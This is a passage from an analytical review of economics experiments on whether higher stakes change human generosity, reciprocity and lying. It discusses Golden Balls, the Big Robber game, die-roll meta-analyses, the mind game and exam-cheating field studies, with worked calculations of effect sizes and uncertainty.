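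They tested this idea using the largest jackpot each pair could have won, which the host announced before the final draw. If contestants judge the money against what it might have been, £2,000 should look smaller to a pair who could have won £100,000 than to a pair who could have won £10,000. In the early episodes, doubling the possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points. In the later episodes the effect disappeared, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew better what a normal prize was. Across all episodes the effect was not statistically significant.

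The game show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants choose between a sure payment and a gamble, provides similar evidence. Post and colleagues recreated the show in a classroom with average prizes of €40 or €400. Within each version, people became more cautious as the sums grew, but choices were similar between the two versions despite the tenfold difference in prizes.

In most experiments on stakes, each participant plays for only one size of pot and has nothing to compare it with. If people judge money partly by comparison, these experiments could miss an effect that would appear if the same person played for both small and large sums. Bellemare's dictators played for all three amounts, which may help explain why a fourfold increase changed their behaviour when much larger increases elsewhere did not.

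The show also provides some evidence of reciprocity. In earlier rounds, contestants had voted on whom to remove. Those whose final opponent had voted against them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, though there were only 28 of them. This differs from negative reciprocity in the ultimatum game, where players give up money to punish an unfair offer. Contestants on the show could withhold kindness without losing money, because stealing never earns less than splitting.

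Contestants showed no corresponding sign of positive reciprocity. Those who promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so than those who made no promise, but their opponents were no more likely to split in return.

### Robbing sixteen people at once

In the Bangladeshi taking game and on *Golden Balls*, a selfish choice hurts one person, whereas fraud and embezzlement often take a little from each of many people. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022) designed the Big Robber game to study such cases in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses*. One participant, the robber, can anonymously take half, a third, a tenth or none of the earnings of 16 others. Half comes to about €100.

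More than half of the robbers took the maximum. The experiment's 640 participants came from the student population that behavioural economists usually study. They also played standard two-person games, including the dictator game, and were as generous towards individuals as people usually are in these games, so the robbers were not an unusually selfish group.

An explanation from the University of Zurich is based on inequality aversion. A robber who takes €100 from one person leaves that person €100 poorer. Splitting that loss among 16 people costs each only €6.25, so the gap between the robber and each victim grows by much less.

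Fehr and Schmidt's model shows how much difference this makes. In the version for groups, a player's dislike of being ahead, b, applies to the average gap between that player and the others. Suppose a robber who is no poorer than the victims takes t from each of n people. The robber gains nt, and the gap with each victim grows by (n + 1)t. Robbing them is worthwhile when

nt > b(n + 1)t, which simplifies to b < n / (n + 1).

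The robber holds back if b is above 0.5 when there is one victim, but b must be above 16/17, or about 0.94, when there are 16. Someone with a b of 0.7 would therefore share equally with one stranger but take as much as possible from 16.

The amount t cancels out, so in this model the robber would behave the same way if the total were €1. The experiment cannot show that €100 was enough to overcome people's scruples, because it changed the number of victims as well as the size of the gain. Alós-Ferrer thinks the size matters too, and suggests that in Western societies "100 euros might already be enough" for many people to harm a large group. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could let some robbers take €100 from one person and others take ten cents from each of 16.

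### Shares and amounts

Whether generosity shrinks as stakes grow can depend on whether one measures the share given or the amount. In the giving version of the Bangladeshi dictator game, the average share fell from 25 percent to 3.7 percent, but the average gift rose from 25 taka to 370, or from a quarter of a day's income to almost four days'. Across both versions, the amount left to the other person rose from 27 taka to 1,816.

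The amount dictators give is a better measure than the share of how much they will sacrifice for a norm, because a larger pot does not raise the price of giving. By this measure, they became more generous. The share indicates whether they still thought the other person had a claim to part of the money. In the giving version, that belief seems to have mostly disappeared.

The amounts also bear on Rabin's argument that kindness has a maximum value in money, which implies that gifts should stop growing once the pot is large enough. In the giving version, gifts grew about fifteenfold while the pot grew a hundredfold. This rules out a maximum of around 25 taka but not one of a few hundred. Finding the maximum would require testing at least one more pot, of about 100,000 taka.

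For receivers, the share returned is more informative because the kindness they receive grows with the stakes. The sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third of the money, which is 40 taka out of 120 or 1,000 out of 3,000. Receivers in the 200-taka game returned 46 percent, well above that point, and the German receivers returned the same share when the stakes were ten times as large. Repaying trust therefore seems to hold up better than sharing a windfall as stakes rise, at least up to about €100 in Germany. In Bangladesh, where the money was worth weeks of income, the evidence on the share returned is less clear.

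When people choose between splitting and stealing, the only thing to count is how many cooperate, so neither measure fits. On *Golden Balls*, the share who cooperated fell by about 28 percentage points as the stakes grew, all of it before they reached about a month's pay.

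## Die rolls and coin flips with varied payoffs

In trust and dictator games, a selfish choice takes money from another player. Someone who lies about a private die roll usually takes it only from the experimenter, so generosity and reciprocity give them little reason to tell the truth. Die-roll and coin-flip tasks therefore come closer to testing honesty alone. They are also quick and cheap, and researchers have run hundreds of them, though nearly always for small sums.

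### Tripling the payment in Zurich

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran their die-roll task, which took less than ten minutes, at the end of other experimenters' sessions. Of the 389 students who played for the normal payments and had not taken part before, 35 percent claimed the top payment of 5 francs and 6 percent claimed nothing. If everyone had reported honestly, each figure would have been about 17 percent. The group's standardised report was 0.41.

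In some sessions, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled every payment for half the students, so that the top claim earned 15 francs, or about $12. The other half played for the normal amounts.

| Claim | Normal payments (79 students) | Tripled payments (80 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 9 |
| 1 franc (3 if tripled) | 8 | 4 |
| 2 francs (6) | 12 | 12 |
| 3 francs (9) | 12 | 7 |
| 4 francs (12) | 14 | 22 |
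| 5 francs (15) | 31 | 26 |

The standardised report was 0.413 with normal payments and 0.335 with tripled ones. The difference has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true effect could range from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.12. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe the pattern as stable because honest people, partial liars and full liars seem to be present at both payment levels. They also concede that a threefold increase is not very large.

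Their method of counting honest people shows how little researchers can learn from groups of this size. Multiplying the number of zero claims by six gives an honest share of 15 percent at normal stakes and 68 percent at tripled stakes, but only two students claimed zero in the first group and nine in the second. The normal-stakes group was probably the unusual one, because the students with tripled payments made much the same claims as the full sample of 389.

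In another treatment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi raised the payment for a four from 4 francs to 4.90, so claiming a five instead earned only 0.10 more. Of these students, 32 percent claimed a five, compared with 42 percent of those who played for normal payments in the same sessions. Chance could explain this difference too.

Taking part a second time changed students' reports much more than tripling the money did. Among the 111 students who took part twice, the standardised report rose from 0.26 in the first session to 0.61 in the second. Some may have worried about detection at first and stopped worrying when nothing happened. If so, part of the honesty in one-off experiments comes from unfamiliarity with the task.

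### Ninety studies together

A single experiment with 80 people per group cannot detect a small effect of stakes, but pooling many experiments might reveal one. Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 studies containing 429 treatments and 270,616 reports by 44,390 people in 47 countries. They obtained the original data for 54 of the studies and reconstructed the rest from published tables and graphs. A little over half the participants were students, and the others included bankers, children and nuns.

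The claim that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying is based on a mean standardised report of 0.234. That mean gives every report equal weight, so a person who reported 30 coin flips counts 30 times. About a quarter of participants made repeated reports. If everyone else reported once, this quarter produced nearly nine-tenths of the data, and people in repeated tasks claim less per report than people in one-shot tasks. When Abeler and colleagues gave each person equal weight, the mean rose to 0.321. Two-thirds is therefore a more accurate estimate of the share of the possible gain that people give up on a single private roll.

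Abeler and colleagues measured stakes as the gap between the highest and lowest payment, converted to 2015 dollars and adjusted for purchasing power. If an experimenter paid only one participant in ten, the gap was divided by ten. The average stake was $4.48, and the largest was $50, in Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiments.

Across all 429 treatments, Abeler and colleagues found that each extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 in the standardised report. But studies that pay more may also differ in other respects, such as the kind of people who take part, so they made a separate estimate from the 11 studies that varied the payment within the study, with 94 treatments and 7,896 people. In those studies, each extra dollar raised the standardised report by 0.003.

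The comparison within studies is cleaner because experimenters usually assigned people to high or low payments at random. It may still overstate the effect of stakes, since researchers who vary the payment and find no effect may be less likely to publish. The two estimates might also differ just because the 11 studies are a small and unusual selection. To check this, Abeler and colleagues drew 94 of the 429 treatments at random 10,000 times and repeated the first calculation each time. The slope was above 0.003 in 28 percent of the draws, so the estimates could easily differ in sign just because of which studies happened to vary the payment.

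Abeler and colleagues are right that an extra dollar makes little difference, but their two slope estimates imply very different behaviour at $50, the top of their range. With a slope of 0.003 per dollar, raising the stake from $4.48 to $50 lifts the standardised report from 0.23 to 0.37, an increase of more than half. With a slope of −0.005, the same change lowers it to almost zero, which would mean complete honesty.

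About a third of the data come from experiments with six equally likely outcomes, which Abeler and colleagues sorted into four groups by payment size. The spread of claims did not differ systematically between the groups, and in all four, people claimed the second-highest outcome more often than chance predicts. Partial lying therefore persists as payments rise, at least among the fairly small sums in these studies.

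### Extending the line beyond $50

Abeler and colleagues infer that even larger incentives are unlikely to produce full lying, meaning a standardised report of 1. One way to test this inference is to extend their lines. Starting from 0.234, the within-study line needs

(1 − 0.234) / 0.003 ≈ 255

extra dollars to reach 1. The between-study line slopes downwards and never gets there. At $200, it predicts a score of about −0.74, which would mean that most people lied to their own disadvantage.

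The standard errors widen the range further. The between-study slope has a standard error of 0.001 if each person is treated as an independent observation, and 0.003 if the calculation allows for similarities among people in the same study. The table uses 0.003. For the within-study slope, Abeler and colleagues report only the standard error that treats people as independent, 0.001.

| Estimate | Slope per dollar | Extra dollars needed for full lying |
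|---|---|---|
| Within studies, best estimate | +0.003 | about $255 |
| Within studies, top of 95 percent interval | +0.005 | about $155 |
| Within studies, bottom of interval | +0.001 | about $770 |
| Between studies, best estimate | −0.005 | never |
| Between studies, top of interval | +0.001 | about $770 |
| Between studies, bottom of interval | −0.011 | never |

If allowing for similarities within studies also tripled the error of the within-study slope, its interval would run from about −0.003 to +0.009. The data would then be consistent both with lying becoming total once the payoff rises by about $85 and with it never becoming total, however high the payoff.

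The slopes therefore don't support the inference that higher pay would fail to produce full lying. Nor do they show that a few hundred dollars would be enough, because the relationship may not be linear. The within-study slope implies that the standardised report rises by about 0.135 between $5 and $50. If the rise continues in a straight line, full lying takes about $260. If instead each further tenfold increase in the stake adds another 0.135, the values at $5 and $50 are the same, but the report reaches only 0.50 at $500 and 0.64 at $5,000, and full lying takes about $2.4 million.

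A standardised report of exactly 1 may also be too strict a definition of giving in. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, so nobody had to lie to get the maximum. Five still took less than 5 francs, and the group's standardised report was 0.91. Some people apparently don't want to look greedy, and a group in which everyone was willing to lie might score no higher.

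Experimenters could test the inference directly with a die-roll experiment that pays as much as Cameron's largest ultimatum pot in Indonesia, which was worth about $400 in purchasing power. That is more than the straight line requires, and payments of that size would be affordable in a low-income country. The experiment would also show how people respond to stakes worth several months' living costs, which the 90 studies cannot show.

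### Reward size in four tasks

Gerlach and colleagues carried out a separate meta-analysis of 558 anonymous, one-shot experiments, which used sender-receiver games and number-grid tasks as well as die rolls and coin flips. For each task, they estimated how the standardised report changes with each extra dollar a person could gain, adjusting for differences in setting and participants. In the table, one percentage point equals 0.01 on the standardised scale.

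| Task | Experiments | Mean standardised report | Change per extra dollar (standard error), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 51% | +1 (0.45) |
| Coin flip | 163 | 31% | +0.46 (0.17) |
| Die roll | 129 | 30% | 0 (0.20) |
| Number grids | 101 | 17% | 0 (0.05) |

These comparisons are between experiments, so something other than payment may have caused the differences. Gerlach and colleagues also looked at 33 studies that randomly assigned participants to a high or low payment and kept everything else the same. Higher payments led to more lying in the sender-receiver game but not in the other tasks. The coin-flip effect disappeared, which suggests that the experiments with larger prizes had something else in common that encouraged lying.

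The estimate of zero for die rolls is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.20 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.4 points per dollar to a rise of 0.4. That range includes the within-study slope that Abeler and colleagues found, which is 0.3 points on this scale, so the estimate is compatible with a slow increase in lying. The estimate for the number grids is more precise, with an interval of about 0.1 points either way.

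Gerlach and colleagues also found that the size of an increase in payment did not predict the change in lying, whether they measured the increase as a multiple or in dollars. They conclude that people respond to money in the sender-receiver game because of something about the game other than the size of the sum.

The payment, the setting and the type of participant together explained none of the variation between die-roll experiments and 13 percent of the variation between coin-flip experiments. Most of the difference in lying between groups is still unexplained, which makes a modest effect of stakes easy to miss.

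Gerlach and colleagues report substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all their measures. If researchers don't publish unremarkable results, the small experiments that are published will tend to have extreme results. One of the paper's corrections, called trim and fill, adds imaginary experiments in place of missing ones until the results lie symmetrically around the average. It lowered the average standardised report for die rolls and number grids, raised it for sender-receiver games and hardly changed it for coin flips. A separate test checked whether smaller samples had more extreme results. It found only a marginal link for number grids and none for the other three tasks. The evidence of bias in these averages is therefore weaker than the paper's general statement suggests.

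These corrections apply to how much people lie, but the question about stakes concerns the difference in lying between high and low payments. If publication bias inflates measured lying equally in both groups of a study, that difference stays the same. Selective publication based on the difference itself would be more serious, and it could bias the estimate in either direction. A researcher may shelve a study in which the size of the payment made no difference, but journals may also welcome the striking result that people don't lie more for more money.

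### More money and other participants

An experiment with 560 people in Rennes, France, found less lying at the highest payments. Le Maux and colleagues showed participants six boxes on a screen, each hiding a number from one to six, and asked them to report the number in the first box they opened. Reporting a higher number paid more, up to €0.60, €6 or €24 depending on the group. Each person played 20 rounds. The computer recorded the true number, so the researchers could count individual lies. After each round, some participants also learned how many others in their group of five had told the truth, but this information made little difference on average.

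| Top payment | People | Lies, without information on others | Lies, with information | Never lied | Lied sometimes | Lied at every chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.60 | 160 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 35.6% | 51.9% | 12.5% |
| €6 | 215 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% | 11.6% |
| €24 | 185 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 5.4% |

A tenfold increase in payment, from €0.60 to €6, had no clear effect on lying, but a further fourfold increase reduced it by about a third. At the highest payments, more people were honest in every round, and those who lied only sometimes did so in 35 percent of rounds, compared with 44 percent at the lowest payments. Le Maux and colleagues reported the same fall in the published version of the study in 2024.

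This result is evidence against the idea that lying simply becomes more common as the prize grows. It is weaker evidence about private lies, because the computer recorded the true outcomes. Participants said afterwards that they had not worried about punishment, but they may still have disliked the thought of a researcher seeing them lie for €24.

The stakes were also smaller than the top payments suggest. A participant in the highest group would have earned at least €80 if all 20 rounds had counted, but the average payment across the whole experiment was €19.94, so evidently only some rounds counted. If only one round in 20 counted, lying in a given round to get the highest payment instead of the lowest would have earned a participant an extra €1 on average, not €20.

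Other experiments have found small effects or none. Rahwan and colleagues summarized their 2018 result in their paper's title, *High stakes: A little more cheating, a lot less charity*. The slight rise in cheating is consistent with the within-study slope in the meta-study, and the drop in charity resembles the earlier finding that dictators keep a larger share as the sums grow.

Much of the evidence comes from students, who tend to claim more than other people. In the 90 studies, the average standardised report was about 0.1 higher for students, roughly the difference that $30 would make at the within-study slope. Students might also respond differently to larger payments. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026), published in the *European Economic Review*, reports a die-roll experiment with a broader online sample from the United Kingdom. As in earlier experiments with students,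 changing the stakes did not change how much people lied.

Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026) registered a further test, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, at the University of California San Diego in April 2026. They planned to recruit 1,250 people online, in five groups of 250. Two groups would play for a real prize of $1 or $10, two would imagine a prize of the same size, and one would have no prize. The main outcome is how many people claim to have rolled a five. The registration gives no results.

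Comparing imaginary prizes with real ones should show whether money matters at all in this task. The trial is much less suited to finding a gradual effect of stakes. Its power calculations give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between groups. If the within-study slope in the meta-study applies here, raising the prize from $1 to $10 would increase the share of people claiming a five by only about 2 points. Detecting that rise would take roughly 7,000 people in each group if around 40 percent claim a five. Finding no difference between $1 and $10 would therefore leave the gradual increase as plausible as before.

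### People who respond in opposite directions

The average level of lying can stay the same even if many individuals respond to the stakes. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) point out that earlier experiments used fairly small payoffs and gave each participant only one size of payoff. In two experiments, they had the same people report many die rolls for different amounts, including some above €100, and found that the size of the payoff mattered. According to Le Maux and colleagues, this work suggests that some people ignore the payoff, others lie more as it rises, and others lie less.

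A small example shows how these responses can cancel out. Suppose 100 people of four types each flip a coin and get the losing side. The table shows how many of them lie to claim a prize.

| Type | People | Lie for $1 | Lie for $10 | Lie for $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never lie | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted by larger prizes | 25 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Deterred by larger prizes | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
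| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The standardised report is 0.40 at every prize, but between $1 and $50 ten people start lying and ten stop, so a fifth of the group changes its behaviour. An experimenter who gave each prize to a separate group would get the same results from a population of 40 people who always lie and 60 who never do.

The direction of a small effect then depends on who takes part. If larger prizes tempted 30 of the 100 people and deterred 20, the number of liars would rise from 38 to 42 between $1 and $50. If they tempted 20 and deterred 30, it would fall from 42 to 38. Slightly different samples could therefore produce slopes with opposite signs, as in the meta-study.

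The mixture also affects what happens at larger sums. Once everyone in the tempted group is lying and everyone in the deterred group has stopped, the total is 45, and it stays there if the other two types never change. But if the discomfort that deters people stops growing at some point, a large enough prize would lead them to lie again, and the total would rise to 70. Results up to $50 would look the same in both cases.

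People in the deterred group lie for a small sum but not for a large one, perhaps because a larger false claim is more shameful or more suspicious. In discussing Hilbig and Thielmann's work, Gerlach and colleagues suggest that greater rewards may tempt some potential liars but make others more afraid of being shamed.

The Rennes experiment is consistent with such a mixture but cannot measure it, because each participant played for only one level of payment and the table of types therefore shows only net changes. The share who never lied was 12.5 points higher at €24 than at €0.60. Larger payments could have deterred 12.5 percent of people and tempted nobody, or deterred 20 percent and tempted 7.5 percent. Testing the same people at several payments would distinguish these cases, although an offer of €100 might make €5 look trivial, as large jackpots may have done with smaller sums on *Golden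 Balls*.

There is better evidence that some people behave consistently. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi looked at 25 students who claimed less than 4 francs on their second visit. These students' first-visit claims had been spread almost evenly over all six payments, as honest claims would be. Since honest students sometimes roll a high-paying number too, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi scaled this group up and estimated that at least 35 percent of the students were honest both times.

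People who lie whenever it pays seem to be much rarer than one-shot die rolls suggest. When participants report a long series of coin flips, chance can't plausibly explain an unbroken run of wins. Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than one participant in 20 claimed to win every time, whereas about a fifth of participants in the one-shot die roll appeared to be full liars. Some people who claim the maximum once are evidently unwilling to do it every time.

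Individual responses may also depend on which payment the experimenter changes. Gibson and colleagues varied only the payment for an honest earnings announcement, and students lied more as that payment fell. In Rennes, all the payments rose together, so a lie gained more but also meant claiming a larger sum, and people lied less when the payments were highest. Both results could be explained if people become more reluctant to lie as the amount claimed grows, as in Le Maux and colleagues' model. That reluctance would hold back someone in Rennes who had to claim €24, but it would stay the same for Gibson and colleagues' students, because the payment for their lie never changed.

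## Lying when exposure is impossible

Lying stays roughly level as prizes grow in experiments with private die rolls, but these experiments cannot establish why. Honest participants may dislike lying more than they value any prize on offer, or a larger prize may make them both more tempted to lie and more afraid of exposure. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by raising the prize in a game where nobody could prove a lie.

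### Four prizes in San Diego

In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) ran the mind game alongside an ordinary die roll. In the mind game, participants also wrote down the number they rolled, so they could report the roll truthfully and lie only about whether it matched the number they had thought of. The figures are in Kajackaite's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study.

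In a variation of the die game, participants first spent 15 minutes typing up old questionnaires without pay, which might have given them an excuse to cheat. In a variation of the mind game, a "no" sent the prize to another participant, so the experimenter paid the same amount either way and nobody had a reason to tell the truth just to spare the research budget. The table shows the percentage who claimed to have won, with 75 people for each game and prize. If everyone were honest, about 17 percent would say they had won.

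| Prize | Die roll | Die roll after unpaid work | Mind game | Mind game with second player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 32% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 32% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 29% | 49% | 49% |

The size of the prize made no detectable difference in the die rolls. In both mind games, winning claims became significantly more common as the prize grew, though the increase was uneven. Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that lying stayed level in the die rolls because larger prizes also made people more worried about exposure. Without that worry, they argue, many people lie once the gain exceeds a fixed cost of lying.

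This conclusion requires the prize to matter more in the mind game than in the die roll. With a prize of $50 instead of $1, claims were 17 percentage points higher in the basic mind game and 2 points lower in the basic die roll. That 19-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so these two games alone are not quite convincing evidence. With the variations included, the difference is about 21 points with a standard error of about 8, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

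Kajackaite also reports that men's rate of lying was about 10 points higher than women's in the die rolls, but not significantly higher in the mind games. She suggests that women are more averse to the risk of getting caught. The gap in the mind games was still about 6 points, so the data do not show that it really shrank.

### Who stayed honest for $50

At the top prize, 51 percent of participants in each mind game reported no match and went without the money. About one honest person in six would have matched by luck and truthfully reported it, so the estimated share of honest people is 51 × 6/5, or about 61 percent. The same calculation gives 82 percent for the $1 prize in the basic mind game.

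If each person has a fixed aversion to lying, about 18 percent of people would lie for $1, another 20 percent would lie for $50 but not for $1, and the remaining 61 percent would need more than $50 or would never lie. Only the middle group clearly weighs the gain against that aversion, and its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 39 percent.

In these results, the population looks more like Koford and Penno's two types, with a third group in between, than like people for whom the smallest payment they would lie for is spread evenly from $0 to $100. With an even spread, fewer people would have lied for $1, and the share who lied would have risen more as the payment grew.

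The honest majority at $50 is this experiment's best evidence that norms hold at any stake, but $50 was only about five and a half hours' pay at California's minimum wage, then $9 an hour. Across the two mind games combined, each tenfold increase in the prize raised the share of people who claimed to have won by about 11 percentage points. If that continued, about 60 percent would claim to have won at $500 and 72 percent at $5,000. The experiment tested only four prizes, which is too few to show whether the increase would continue or level off.

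Kajackaite offers three possible explanations for why some people stayed honest: the prizes were too small, they had some other concern that the experiment did not identify, or they were unwilling to lie for money. That other concern could be suspicion, which the mind game does not remove.

Kajackaite and Gneezy asked 130 people at a seminar about their own honesty, and all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the downsides. A seminar audience may be unusual, and it is easier to admit that some amount would make you lie than to say how much. Still, the answers suggest that some people who won't lie for $50 think they would lie for more.

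### When the experimenter can check

Abeler and colleagues studied concern about exposure by comparing a private draw with one that a computer recorded. Students in Nottingham drew a number from one to ten and earned that many pounds. In the private version, 155 students drew a numbered chip from an envelope and wrote down the result.

In the recorded version, 133 students made the draw on a computer and then paid themselves from an envelope holding ten £1 coins. They chose their own seats and left without signing a receipt or meeting the experimenter. The experimenter could tell from the coins left at each desk that somebody had taken too much, but not who.

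Students claimed considerably less in the recorded version, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation if students believed nobody could identify them. They seem to have disliked the idea of someone knowing about the lie, even someone who could not connect it with their name.

The coins complicate the comparison, because pocketing extra money may feel more like theft than writing down a false number does. Some people still lied when their draw was recorded, and about 60 percent of those who lied took all ten coins.

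Anonymity seems to matter less. Abeler and colleagues ran the recorded version with another 69 students without hiding who had made each claim. Fewer lied, but chance could explain the difference. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that a double-blind procedure, which hid each participant's identity from the experimenter, increased lying only slightly in their die-roll task.

The Nottingham students could gain at most £9 by lying, and Abeler and colleagues did not vary the payments. Their test shows that concern about exposure reduces lying, but it cannot show that this concern grows with the money. The concern would have to grow for lying to stay level as prizes rise, and the evidence that it does comes from the San Diego games.

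### Paying to look honest

In most experiments, an honest report satisfies both a person who wants to be honest and a person who only wants to look honest. Hao and Houser's *Honest Lies* (2011) separated these motives by having participants make two decisions. Participants first predicted how likely each face of a fair four-sided die was to come up. They then rolled the die and were paid according to how well the prediction matched the result.

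| Prediction | Pay if the favoured face comes up | Pay otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for one face | $25 | $0 |
| 40% for one face, 20% for each of the others | $19 | $14 |
| 25% for each face | $15.63 | $15.63 |

One group rolled a fair die in private and reported their own results. A participant who planned to lie could predict one face with certainty, claim to have rolled it and collect $25, but such a confident prediction would look suspicious. In a comparison group whose rolls the experimenter checked, 69 of 70 people gave no face more than a 50 percent chance, so Hao and Houser counted any prediction within that limit as honest-looking.

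Among those who reported their own rolls, 95 percent of predictions were honest-looking. Many of these people then lied about the roll. Of the 52 whose predictions made some faces pay more than others, 71 percent claimed a result with the highest pay, compared with 30 percent expected by chance. Using a statistical model, Hao and Houser estimated that 44 percent of people were truthful. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a share L of people always claim the best result and the rest are honest, then

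L + 0.30 × (1 − L) = 0.71,

so L is about 0.59, which leaves 41 percent honest.

Hao and Houser conclude that 95 percent of participants were willing to pay to look honest, while only 44 percent had an intrinsic preference for honesty. The first figure is probably too high, because truthful people and people who never think of the trick also make honest-looking predictions. The people who later claimed the best result are clearer evidence, because they had given up about $6 of the possible $25 by first making a believable prediction.

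The 44 percent estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only 52 people, and two other models, which fit the data less well, give estimates of 34 and 28 percent. The stakes were small, too. Lying about the roll after a 40 percent prediction gains only $5, so the experiment cannot show how many of the truthful people would have lied for more.

### Easier to hide or easier to excuse

The mind game may encourage lying by making it easier to excuse. Someone who reports a die roll knows what the die showed, but someone who thought of a two may come to believe that it was a four, or may never have settled on a number before rolling. Abeler and colleagues note that participants in die-roll tasks can hardly doubt whether they lied, whereas people outside the laboratory may find it easier to tell a story that preserves their self-image. The mind game reproduces some of that ambiguity.

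If people find it easier to excuse a lie to themselves in the mind game, they lie more there partly because lying bothers them less, and the comparison overstates how much the fear of being proven a liar had restrained them. An excuse that worked equally well at every prize would not explain why lying rose with the prize, but people may try harder to convince themselves when there is more money to gain.

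The unpaid typing gave participants a grievance that could justify cheating, but it had no significant effect on how much they lied. This is a limited check, because resentment at unpaid work is a different excuse from uncertainty about what one was thinking. A better test would have participants write their number on a slip of paper and take it home. The experimenter still could not prove a lie, but participants would find it harder to deceive themselves.

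Another objection is that larger rewards sometimes greatly increase lying even when the experimenter knows the truth. In *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, Belot and van de Ven (2019) had Amsterdam students play sellers who tried to convince a buyer that a product was good, while the experimenter knew its true quality. In the first half of the experiment, sellers with a bad product lied 48 percent of the time when convincing the buyer earned them an extra €6, and 87 percent of the time when it earned them an extra €30.

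Kajackaite's discussion of sender-receiver games suggests why exposure mattered less here. The rules of those games offer a false message as an option, so participants have little reason to fear consequences for sending one. In a die-roll task, participants are told to report the result, so a false report violates the instructions. Concern about exposure may therefore depend on whether people expect the experimenter to see the lie as cheating or as part of the game.

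Lying may also depend on the amount claimed rather than the amount gained. Kajackaite describes a related experiment in which 390 people in Cologne each opened one of ten boxes on a screen and were paid €1 to €10 according to the number they reported finding inside. The computer recorded the true number. Of those who found a one, 47 percent lied, compared with 5 percent of those who found a nine. Most liars claimed a ten, so people who found low numbers gained more from a lie without making a larger claim. In the San Diego die roll, the gain and the claim rose together.

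### Later tests

A later experiment supports the finding that people lie more when nobody can check. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) compared an online game that made the random draw on participants' screens with one in which they thought of a colour before opening one of ten boxes to reveal a colour. Observability had a particularly strong effect. The paper warns that online games with recorded draws may miss differences between treatments. This is a reason for caution about flat lying rates in experiments where a computer records the true outcome.

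The finding that lying increases with the prize has less independent support. In *Would you lie about your mother's birthday?*, von Loessl, Bühren and colleagues (2024) asked 2,689 Germans online for their mother's birthday, which most people know but the researchers did not. One group stood to earn 50 cents times the day of the month plus 10 cents times the number of the month, so 31 December was worth €16.70. For another group the amounts were ten times as large, up to €167. Participants in both groups had a one-in-ten chance of being paid.

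People lied only a little, and the size of the payment made little difference, even at €167. This suggests that removing the possibility of proof is not enough to make people lie more for more money.

The task differs from the mind game in ways that may explain the result. A mother's birthday appears in official records, so a cautious participant could imagine someone checking it. Claiming 31 December is also much less believable than claiming a one-in-six match. The treatment groups were also fairly small, with 221 people giving a date at the lower payments and 119 at the higher ones. Because participants had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, the top amounts were worth only €1.67 and €16.70 on average. The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about generalising from San Diego, but it is not a failed replication.

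### Copying in Mexican exams

A field experiment in Mexican high schools raised the reward for cheating by paying for improvement in mathematics exams. The money went to students, to their teachers, or to students, teachers and school administrators together. Martinelli, Parker and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating and Incentives*, estimated how many students copied by comparing the similarity of answers within a classroom, where students could copy from one another, with the similarity between classrooms, where they could not.

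*Learning to cheat* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that between 5 and 7.5 percent of students cheated when there were no payments. When students could earn money, the rate was 11 percent in the first year, about 27 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. The results were nearly identical when teachers and administrators were paid as well. When only teachers were paid, cheating stayed at about its usual level, so students responded to money they would receive themselves.

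The increase over time suggests that students had to believe in the reward before they would cheat for it. In the first year, some may not have known about the payments or may have doubted they would arrive. Students may also have learned that copying carried little risk. State staff supervised the exams but evidently did not prevent widespread copying. Students obtained roughly 65 to 72 percent of the payments through cheating.

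This is stronger evidence than a laboratory game can provide that rewards can weaken honesty in an important setting, but it does not isolate the effect of fearing exposure. The researchers compared payment with no payment rather than large payments with small ones, and they did not vary the supervision. Students also influenced one another. In one school, nobody cheated in one classroom, while more than 75 percent of students cheated in another. A student in the second classroom had less reason to worry about looking dishonest, since most classmates were copying too.

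In *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024) report a field experiment that varied supervision in university exams. Under normal monitoring, at least 7.7 percent of pairs of neighbouring students copied. Close monitoring eliminated the copying, but having students sign a declaration of honesty doubled it.

Kajackaite draws a lesson about exams from the San Diego games. If students think they may be caught, and worry about it more as the stakes rise, one important exam may produce less cheating than several small ones. If they see little risk, the larger reward will encourage cheating, and several small exams are better.

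## Lying when another person bears the loss

A lie in a sender-receiver game costs another participant money, unlike a lie about a private die roll, and raising the stakes usually increases both the sender's gain and the receiver's loss. In the original 2005 experiment, option A was better for the receiver and option B was better for the sender. Gneezy varied the sender's gain and the receiver's loss separately, with 75 pairs for each set of payoffs.

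| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Sender's gain from a lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

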